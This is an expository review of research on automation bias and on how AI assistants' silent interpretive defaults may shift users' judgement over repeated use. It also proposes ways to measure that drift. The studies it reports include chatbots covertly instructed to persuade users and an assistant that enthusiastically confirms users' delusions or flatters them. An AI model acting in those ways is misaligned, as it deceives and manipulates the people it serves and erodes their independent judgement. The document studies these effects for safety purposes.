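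Some of this deference is not specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The manager might accept a revenue ranking from a junior analyst just as easily, although an analyst who knew about the discount would be more likely to ask what she wanted.

### A chatbot in real consultations

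A large trial in two Chinese hospitals seems to contradict these experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes a report with a medical history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, two-thirds of whom used PreA. Consultations were 29 per cent shorter for patients who used it without staff help than for those who didn't use it.

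Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested for automation bias by training a classifier to distinguish 576 clinical notes on patients who had used PreA from 300 on patients who hadn't. They reasoned that the notes would look different if doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The classifier did no better than chance, and the two groups of notes showed no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot had written.

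That conclusion is too strong, mainly because copying can't be detected in the notes if the chatbot usually suggests the diagnosis that the doctor would have made anyway. If 5 per cent of PreA's diagnoses were wrong and doctors accepted half of those, only about 14 of the 576 notes would contain a copied error, and a classifier trained on fewer than 600 notes would be unlikely to detect them. Nobody planted errors in the reports, which would have been unethical with real patients, so the trial can't show how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

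The doctors' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in about two-thirds of cases and disagreed in only a few per cent. In the rest, the doctor's notes were blank. High agreement could mean that PreA was accurate or that doctors copied it. Of the 111 doctors, 72 found PreA useful for decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions presumably influenced some of their decisions.

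The setting and the task could still explain part of the difference. The doctors read each report for about 15 seconds on the patient's phone, which was meant to prevent copying, and then talked to the patient. The conversation gave them new evidence that could expose a mistake, whereas participants in the other experiments had only an image or a written case. PreA also listed evidence for and against each diagnosis.

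Doctors can show automation bias even when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The acceptance rate is lower than the mammogram results would suggest.

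Doctors can be vulnerable to an AI's errors and still benefit from using it if the errors are rare enough. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Nobody knows how often assistants misread requests in ordinary use, so we can't conclude that users also benefit overall when assistants make silent assumptions.

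### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. Outside medicine, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested whether this helps. In a randomised experiment, trainee teachers responded to classroom scenarios with the help of AI recommendations, some of them misleading, and those who made their own judgement first were less likely to be misled. According to the study, however, a teacher who rejects a misleading plan may choose a different bad one.

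People can still take good advice after making their own decision. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, then could revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's. Their average scores rose by 18 percentage points.

Deciding first also doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points. The doctors' confidence rose by nearly 6 points. Both this result and that of the trainee teachers' experiment can hold, because that experiment compared people who decided first with people who didn't, while this one compared the same people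 before and after the advice. Deciding first may reduce the effect of wrong advice but still leave a large one.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether 70 clinicians did better seeing the opinion of a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75 per cent. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better than the group that gave their own first. But the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured how well people used good advice, and its scores would hardly reflect any protection against bad advice.

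The trial also revealed a drawback of deciding first and then telling the AI. Clinicians in that group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Telling the AI to disregard the clinician's answers did not fully prevent this. To get an independent second opinion, people need to write down their own answer where the AI can't see it.

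That advice doesn't fully apply to silent assumptions. If the manager writes "top means most profitable" before she asks, she should put it in the request to remove the ambiguity. If she hasn't thought about the definition, she could instead write down which customers she expects to see. If Cedar then isn't at the top of the list, she might wonder what the assistant measured.

### Explanations and other remedies

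Explaining an AI's reasoning to users doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve, or did worse, after a biased response from a language model. Showing physicians the model's chain of reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimates were very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that ran from about 6 to more than 5,800.

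Explaining a diagnosis differs from stating an assumption. A plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis gives the doctor more reasons to believe it, whereas "ranked by revenue" tells the manager what the assistant did without arguing for it. Adding "because revenue is the standard measure of customer value" would make the statement more like the explanations that failed.

RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammogram study, reports several suggestions from Dratsch. Designers could show the probability of each output, hospitals could teach users how the system reasons, and users could be made to feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these. Showing a probability would help with silent assumptions only if it reflected uncertainty about what the user meant as well as about the facts.

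Any remedy that makes people more sceptical can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the oesophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. If the manager became too suspicious, she would recheck lists that were already right and lose much of the time the assistant saves her.

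### Checking an answer against what the user meant

In all these experiments, people judging the wrong advice could see at least part of the evidence against it, in the mammogram, the photograph or the written case. The manager has no such evidence, because her sales records are consistent with the list, which conflicts only with what she intended.

In one respect this makes her task easier than a radiologist's. She needs no special training to know what she wants the list for, and once she reads "ranked by revenue" in the answer, she can check in seconds whether that ranking suits her purpose. Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit most from AI when checking takes this little effort, as when software marks a spot on an image and the doctor looks at it. Checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Liu and colleagues likewise report that people defer more to a machine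 when its output is harder to verify.

If the assumption is silent, the manager first has to realise that there is something to compare. A second radiologist can reread a mammogram, but a colleague can't easily make this comparison for her, because the colleague doesn't know what she meant. She may not have decided herself. According to the study of trainee teachers, early advice can shape how people see the problem as well as the answer they choose. If the revenue ranking leads the manager to think of top customers as the biggest spenders, she will then check the list against a definition she took from it.

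So we can't assume that users accept answers that misread their requests as often as doctors accept wrong diagnoses. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier is a closer comparison. In it, people who had answered no clarifying questions accepted 39 per cent of the recommendations that broke one of their own stated requirements. Users who hadn't stated the requirement would probably catch fewer mistakes, though nobody has measured this.

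An experiment with doctors could test this more directly. Researchers could let them type their own short questions about a written case, then return an answer that is accurate but applies to a different kind of patient, such as the adult dose of a drug when the patient is a child. The researchers could then count how many doctors noticed that the answer didn't apply.

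## Evidence over time: repeated exposure in the laboratory and in ordinary use

A doctor who accepts one wrong diagnosis has made one mistake. Whether silent assumptions have a cumulative influence depends on what happens when people use an assistant again and again. "Cumulative" can mean three different things, which the manager's quarterly request for her top customers illustrates:

- **More errors in total.** She gives one discount to the wrong customer every quarter, so after two years she has made eight mistakes. Her idea of a good customer may not have changed at all.
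- **A growing shift within one person.** Each list moves her a little further towards thinking of top customers as the biggest spenders, until she would rank them that way without the assistant.
- **The same shift across many people.** Managers at hundreds of companies get revenue rankings from the same model and start rewarding the same kind of customer, even if each of them shifts only slightly.

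Evidence for one kind of cumulative influence is not evidence for the others. Errors add up with use even if nobody changes their mind, but showing a growing shift in a person's views requires measuring that person more than once.

### Judging faces with a biased algorithm

The clearest evidence of a growing shift comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their main experiment had three stages:

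1. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition algorithm on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 arrays alone and then 300 with the algorithm. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the algorithm's and could then change theirs.

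The algorithm exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "more sad", it reproduced that lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy when nothing else in the data helps to predict the answer.

A language model could develop a default reading in a similar way. If 70 per cent of managers who ask for top customers mean top by revenue, and nothing in a request shows which ranking the manager means, an assistant will be right most often by always guessing revenue. The other 30 per cent will then never get the ranking they meant.

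In the third stage, people changed their answer on 33 per cent of trials when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3 per cent when it matched. These changes show that people accepted the algorithm's advice, but the answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's are a better measure of whether their own judgement had shifted. In the first block of 50 trials, 50.7 per cent of these initial answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4 per cent by the sixth block.

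Glickman and Sharot repeated the third stage with different partners. In some versions, they misled participants about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

| Source of the answers | What people believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
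| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change (average 51.5%) | |

Both the answers and their label affected people's judgments. People changed their minds nearly three times as often when they thought another person's answers came from an AI. But their bias grew most when the answers actually came from the more biased algorithm.

The growth probably had a limit, because someone who learned to imitate the algorithm perfectly would say "more sad" about 65 per cent of the time, and people had already reached 61 per cent. In a second task, people estimated the share of moving dots travelling to the right, which a biased algorithm overestimated by 25 percentage points. Over five blocks, people's estimates rose by an average of 5 points, and the bias grew by about 1 point per block.

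An accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, so learning from an algorithm can help as well as harm. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. The manager might likewise credit her assistant with teaching her about her customers without realising it had also taught her a definition.

One of the experiments comes close to a real silent assumption. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for a photo of a financial manager. The request left sex and race open, but 85 per cent of the images showed white men. Participants were shown six faces and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed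 no such increase.

The participants in that experiment had not written the request, so the images could not contradict anything they had meant. But the result shows that consistently filling in an unspecified detail the same way can change a later judgement, even after the images are off the screen.

### Whether the bias remains without the AI

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasted, which they say needs further research. In the face experiment, the algorithm was present until the end.

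In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) did remove the AI. They asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about the ten with one mixture of cells. In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it.

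In the second experiment, people who had worked through 60 samples with the AI continued to make its errors when they classified 25 more alone. Because the AI was consistently wrong about the same kind of sample, its errors resemble a default reading more than random mistakes. But the gap between the two phases was short, so the experiment can't show whether people would still make these errors the next day.

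A warning reduced this carry-over. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that telling students the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, although people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

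These results seem to conflict with the writing experiments described earlier, where warnings failed. The difference may be that a wary student could look at the cells and see that the AI was wrong, while a writer had no similar way to check.

Knowing more about the task may not prevent a shift either. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), only people who received AI recommendations changed their decision threshold as the task went on. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold.

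### Amplifying and reversing stereotypes

If people can pick up a bias from an AI, its advice might also counter their existing biases. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested this in four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers in photographs. They judged 24 faces alone, then 24 others with advice they believed came from an AI. Earlier research had measured how strongly people associate each trait with men or women.

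Without advice, people chose somewhat stereotypical traits. Advice that matched the stereotypes increased this bias. When the researchers instead recommended typically male traits for women and typically female traits for men, people chose more typically male traits for women than for men.

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice which challenges stereotypes has less influence than advice which reinforces them. In the second experiment, people's choices showed 46 per cent as much bias as the reinforcing advice, but only 29 per cent as much as the challenging advice. Part of that gap arises because people already leaned towards the stereotypes, so an equal push in each direction would still leave their choices further from neutral on the stereotypical side.

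The third experiment used descriptions written by GPT-3.5 instead of highlighted traits, and the two figures were much closer, at 51 and 45 per cent. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in that experiment but not in the fourth, which gave GPT-3.5 more freedom in its wording.

The reversal shows that the direction of the influence depends on the advice. If the manager's assistant switched its default from revenue to profit, it might push her the other way. However, the experiments can't show a shift that grows over time. Each took about 20 minutes, and the advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so they may have followed it without changing their view of men or women.

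### Following the same people for weeks

In these experiments, people made dozens or hundreds of similar judgements in quick succession, but the manager may go weeks between requests for a customer list, which gives any shift time to fade.

The longest test of hidden influence in ordinary use found almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 Americans used a specially built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

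| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The weekly surveys showed no clear growth. One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 per cent of people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. On average, the chatbot raised the subject in 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for the policy and 1.8 when arguing against it.

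The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't explain everything. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet they changed their minds no more than the others did. The difference is only about one conversation, though, which is too small to show what dozens would do.

A default reading could reach people far more often than a persuasive remark, which needs an opening in the conversation. The manager's assistant ranks by revenue every time she asks. Each exposure may have less effect, though, because the assistant doesn't argue for revenue. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how much she would shift, but it is a good reason not to multiply the effect of a single laboratory session by the number of conversations someone has in a year.

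Studies that contact people again later usually find that an effect has faded but not disappeared:

- In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot that had instructions to favour it. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and by 0.101 three weeks later.
- *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.
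- In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers asked again five to ten months later.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study of moral judgements, suggests that the effect of a conversation lasted for two weeks after it ended, but gives little reason to think the effect grew. The study's index of persuasion rose from 0.087 to 0.158 over that period, but it also rose in the control condition, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two conditions was therefore 0.107 at first and 0.128 later.

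The timing of requests matters because the influence fades. If most of one list's effect on the manager has faded before she asks for the next, repetition may only keep her slightly more focused on revenue than she would otherwise be.

### Changes in how people use the assistant

Even if people's beliefs hardly change, they may come to rely on the assistant more and check it less. They would then miss more of its silent assumptions.

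*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study, provides some evidence of cumulative influence on users. People's rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9 per cent at the start to 28.5 per cent in the fourth week. Their independent thinking, as measured from what they wrote, did not change. The increase in agreement isn't necessarily bad, since the AI was helping people to reject false claims and they may have learned that it was usually right. But people who learn that an assistant is reliable about facts may also stop asking how it has interpreted their questions.

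In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an assistant on five consecutive days. Some versions had access to earlier conversations or the person's questionnaire answers, and one had neither. Changes in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. However, every participant used an assistant, so taking part in the study or answering the same questions every day could have caused some of those changes.

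In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no assistant, while the others discussed personal matters every other day with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The gap between people's willingness to consult AI and their willingness to consult friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, in the flattering group than in the neutral group.

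That difference appeared early and persisted, so it is evidence of a lasting shift but not a growing one. Among the measures taken after each conversation, only people's sense that the assistant understood them grew over the three weeks. Their certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and flattery had no significant effect on their intellectual humility.

The study concerns flattery, so it doesn't show how a default reading would affect users. But a user who feels increasingly well understood may be less likely to suspect a misreading. People felt better understood by the assistant even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations and so wasn't learning about them.

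### Rare problems in 1.5 million conversations

Errors can add up across millions of conversations even if nobody's beliefs drift. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for potentially harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then checked the rest for three kinds of distortion, some of which could include silent assumptions, and rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe.

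| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Where a silent assumption could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | It gives a confident answer based on one side of a story |
| Values | The user systematically hands over moral judgements | It applies a moral standard that the user never chose |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | It writes a message whose aim or tone the user never specified |

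Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. These ratings describe what could happen to the user. Signs that it had happened were rarer. There were signs of false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. The real figures could be higher, because users may act on an answer without returning to say so.

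About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle received a moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

Beliefs were usually distorted when a user described a belief, such as being under surveillance, and Claude enthusiastically agreed. Silent assumptions did not cause most of the distortion, because the user had made the belief clear and Claude didn't have to guess what they meant. In most of the groups of conversations that the researchers identified, the potential distortion escalated over the course of a conversation, but this came from Claude validating what the user already believed.

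When a user describes an argument with their partner and Claude calls the partner a narcissist, Claude is assuming that the user's account is complete. When someone asks what to text a partner, Claude has to choose whether the message should make peace or end the relationship. Some users sent such messages and later regretted them, saying "it wasn't me". Stating the assumed purpose of the message might have prevented some of that regret.

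The ratings don't record whether the request left anything important open, so they can't show how common silent assumptions are. Many silent assumptions would receive no rating. For example, the filter would probably have discarded the manager's request for a customer list as purely technical.

The severe rates are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, and this measure still counts it as agreement when a person rates a conversation "moderate" and the model rates it "severe". Such differences could greatly change the estimated rate of something that happens once in 1,300 conversations.

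Even a low rate produces many cases when a chatbot is widely used. If it had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 cases a day. This is the simplest way harm accumulates, and it doesn't require any user to become more vulnerable over time.

### A rising trend that does not follow individual users

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the rise.

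The trend could still come from a change in who gave feedback. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer reasons to complain, and personal conversations may make up more of the remaining feedback. The researchers also did not track users from one conversation to the next, so the share of affected conversations could rise even if no individual user changed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to conversations showing that the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed signs that the user's actions or values had actually been distorted. These signs often included expressions of regret. People seem to mark an assistant down when they notice the harm, so ratings are unlikely to reveal an assumption that the user has missed.

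### The same shift across many people

A model with a consistent default can influence many people in the same direction even if each uses it only briefly. If 35 analysts had each asked one of Gao and Xiao's Codex agents how trading volume had changed, nearly all would have received an answer that counted shares instead of dollars, and comparing answers would have made that interpretation seem more certain.

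The evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes them interpret questions alike. In a small study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT improved the students' work while they had it, but the benefit disappeared when they worked without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. Their ideas, however, remained more similar to one another's.

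*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) similarly found that people who received strategies from a language model produced a less varied set of ideas, both while using it and afterwards. A shared strategy may affect later work more than a finished answer does, because people can apply it to new problems. If the manager learns from her assistant that choosing top customers means sorting by revenue, she can apply that definition to a new region or product without asking the assistant again.

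Contact with other people may limit this effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. A colleague who thinks of good customers as profitable ones could correct the manager in the same way, as long as the colleague's idea of a good customer didn't come from the same assistant.

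## How to measure interpretive drift across many interactions

None of the studies described so far follows a silent assumption from the assistant's choice to a lasting change in how the user thinks. But researchers have built instruments for parts of that chain, and a full measurement could combine them in four steps:

1. Find the assistant's default readings and compare them with what users meant.
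2. Estimate how often users miss a wrong reading.
3. Measure how much of the assistant's reading users carry over into their own judgement.
4. Run a randomised trial to test whether stating the assumption makes a difference.

The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative, apart from those that come from a study.

### Other measures called drift

The term "interpretive drift" comes from the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studied practitioners of magic in England in the 1980s. *Rebecca Fox on… Interpretive Drift* credits her in an illustrated account of how people become committed to a belief. When someone challenges the belief, the believer re-examines it through a new interpretive frame and finds it convincing. This makes drift hard to measure by asking people about it. If the manager has come to think of top customers as the biggest spenders, she will probably say the revenue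 lists were right all along.

AI researchers use "drift" to mean different things. Wen and colleagues measured "query drift", the difference in meaning between a research agent's first and last search queries within one task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests "intent drift", meaning how well an agent keeps up when the user changes the request. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.59 when the request stayed the same and 0.18 in the hardest version.

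*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models handled faulty requests. Each request had a changed goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong value, or unclear wording. On operating-system and database tasks, these faults cut success by an average of 41 to 50 per cent, depending on the fault. Letting the models ask for clarification improved results on those tasks but worsened them on tasks that used outside services. Some models broke the services' strict input format once they could ask questions, and others gave up too early. The users were language models with fixed personalities, so the results can't show whether a user's views shift.

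### The assistant's default readings

To find a default reading, researchers can send the same request many times, each in a new conversation, and sort the answers by how the assistant interpreted it. They also need to ask a sample of real users what they meant. Users should answer before they see the assistant's response, because the response might change what they think they meant.

Total variation distance is a common way to compare the two sets of readings. *Sample What You Say* (2026) defines it as half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

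TV = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Suppose the assistant ranks customers by revenue in 95 per cent of its answers and by profit in 5 per cent, while 60 per cent of managers have revenue in mind and 40 per cent have profit in mind. The distance between the two splits is ½ × (0.35 + 0.35), or 0.35. It would be 0 if the splits matched and 1 if they had no reading in common.

This distance is not an error rate. The table compares three assistants that have no way of telling which managers mean profit.

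| Assistant's split between revenue and profit | Distance from users | Share of requests misread |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0 | 48% |
| 95/5 | 0.35 | 41% |
| 100/0 | 0.40 | 40% |

The assistant that matches users best as a group makes the most mistakes, because it often gives a profit list to someone who meant revenue. But its mistakes are split evenly between the two directions. With the 95/5 assistant, 38 of every 41 mistakes give a revenue list to someone who meant profit. The distance therefore helps show whether mistakes push users in one direction, but researchers have to measure the error rate separately.

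Some distance is normal even between people. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), groups of human annotators labelling the same passages differed from each other by an average of 0.45, and the combined models differed from the humans by 0.49. Without the human figure, the models would look much worse than they were. Small samples also create distance by chance. Two groups of 20 managers drawn from the same population, split 60/40, would differ by about 0.12 on average.

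Total variation treats every mismatch as equally bad. If "recent orders" could mean the last week, month or year, reading "week" as "month" is a smaller mistake than reading it as "year". For ordered answers like these, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are.

### How many times to repeat a request

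Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give a formula for the number of samples. If an assistant chooses the same reading k times in a row, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that all its other readings together have a probability below ε when:

k ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

Even if an assistant gives ten identical answers, other readings could still appear up to about a quarter of the time. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300.

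Richter and Papadakis gave three models short programming exercises with deliberately incomplete or unclear instructions. On 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically, but the model could still have misread the task. One exercise asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the person who set the exercise wanted the largest whole number. A tool that asks for clarification only when repeated answers disagree would not have detected this misreading.

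The layout of the data an assistant receives can also change which reading it favours. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, asked models about the returns of Indian mutual funds, which come in a "Regular" plan and a cheaper "Direct" one. Most current models gave both figures when they had both. But in 61 of 84 matched pairs of answers, swapping the two columns in the data changed which plan the model listed first. A test of default readings should therefore repeat the request and also vary the data layout and the surrounding conversation.

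Yadav and colleagues also calculated the correct figure for every interpretation, so they could tell from an answer's number which interpretation it was based on. This works well for customer rankings, but relationship advice has no correct figures to compare against.

Researchers need to repeat the measurement when the model changes. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether models read "some" as "some but not all". OLMo-3 did so in 75.6 per cent of cases before further training and in 39.7 per cent after training on examples of reasoning. A user who stays with one product for a year may therefore encounter several default interpretations.

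### The rate of unnoticed errors

The rate of unnoticed errors is the share of requests that the assistant misreads, multiplied by the share of those misreadings that users miss. If the assistant misreads 10 per cent of requests and users miss 70 per cent of those misreadings, 7 per cent of requests end in an unnoticed error. Over 20 independent requests, the chance of at least one unnoticed error is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77 per cent.

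Researchers can estimate the share of misreadings that users miss by planting some. Zheng and colleagues gave each participant three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. The third was sound, which matters because someone who objects to everything would otherwise look like a perfect checker. The test proposed earlier, in which doctors would get accurate answers about the wrong kind of patient, needs some sound answers for the same reason. Researchers should also interview participants afterwards, because someone can notice a misreading and decide it isn't worth correcting.

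The 77 per cent figure depends on the requests being independent, which is unlikely if one person keeps asking for the same kind of thing. A manager who means profit but gets revenue figures this quarter will probably get revenue figures next quarter too. The next table keeps the average at 1.4 unnoticed errors per user over 20 requests but changes how those errors are distributed among users.

| Pattern of errors | Users with at least one | Average number for each affected user |
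|---|---|---|
| All requests independent | 77% | 1.8 |
| The same 10% of users misread every time, with a fresh 70% chance of missing each error | 10% | 14 |
| The same 7% of users misread every time and never notice | 7% | 20 |

When errors repeat for the same person, they affect fewer people, but each of those people gets far more of them. These people are the most likely to drift, and an average error rate doesn't reveal this group. Studies should follow each person through several requests instead of collecting one request from each of many people.

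### Why averaging over users doesn't remove a shared bias

Using a different assistant may not help if the models share defaults. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters.

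Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measured errors as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. For default readings, a useful comparison would be how often two people misread the same request in the same way.

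Averaging also doesn't remove errors that people share. Suppose 1,000 managers estimate how much of their company's profit comes from its three largest customers. Their individual errors are typically 20 percentage points in either direction, and years of revenue rankings have raised everyone's estimate by 5 points. Averaging reduces the random error to about 0.6 points, so the result would be precise but still about 5 points too high. Surveying more managers wouldn't correct this.

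### A model of carry-over

The simplest model of drift assumes that each exposure closes a fixed fraction, c, of the gap between the user's view and the assistant's. After n exposures, the remaining gap is:

gap after n exposures = starting gap × (1 − c)ⁿ

Researchers could measure the manager's view by showing her pairs of customers, in which one spends more and the other is more profitable, and asking her to choose one from each pair. Suppose she initially chooses the bigger spender in 40 per cent of pairs, while the assistant always does. If each list closes 2 per cent of the remaining gap, 50 lists close 64 per cent of the original gap, and she then chooses the bigger spender in 78 per cent of pairs.

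A related measure, weight of advice, is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice when they revise, as a fraction of the distance between the two. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), it averaged 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. People made these revisions with the advice on the screen, so the figures don't show how much of the shift lasts. If each exposure permanently closed 41 per cent of the remaining gap, five would close 93 per cent of the original gap.

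That study also counted any movement away from the advice as zero, which would be a serious problem when measuring a 2 per cent effect. People's answers vary from day to day, so counting only the movements towards the assistant would make it look as if people had drifted even if nobody had.

The face-judging experiment described earlier gives a rough laboratory estimate of c. Over about 250 trials, the share of people's own answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 to 61.4 per cent, while the algorithm's rate was 65 per cent. Each trial therefore closed about half of 1 per cent of the remaining gap. However, the trials came in quick succession, so the effect had no time to fade.

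Fading makes a large difference. The table shows how much of the gap has closed just before the next exposure, first with no fading and then with 10 per cent of the accumulated shift fading between exposures.

| Exposures | No fading | 10% fades each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 25 | 40% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 15% |

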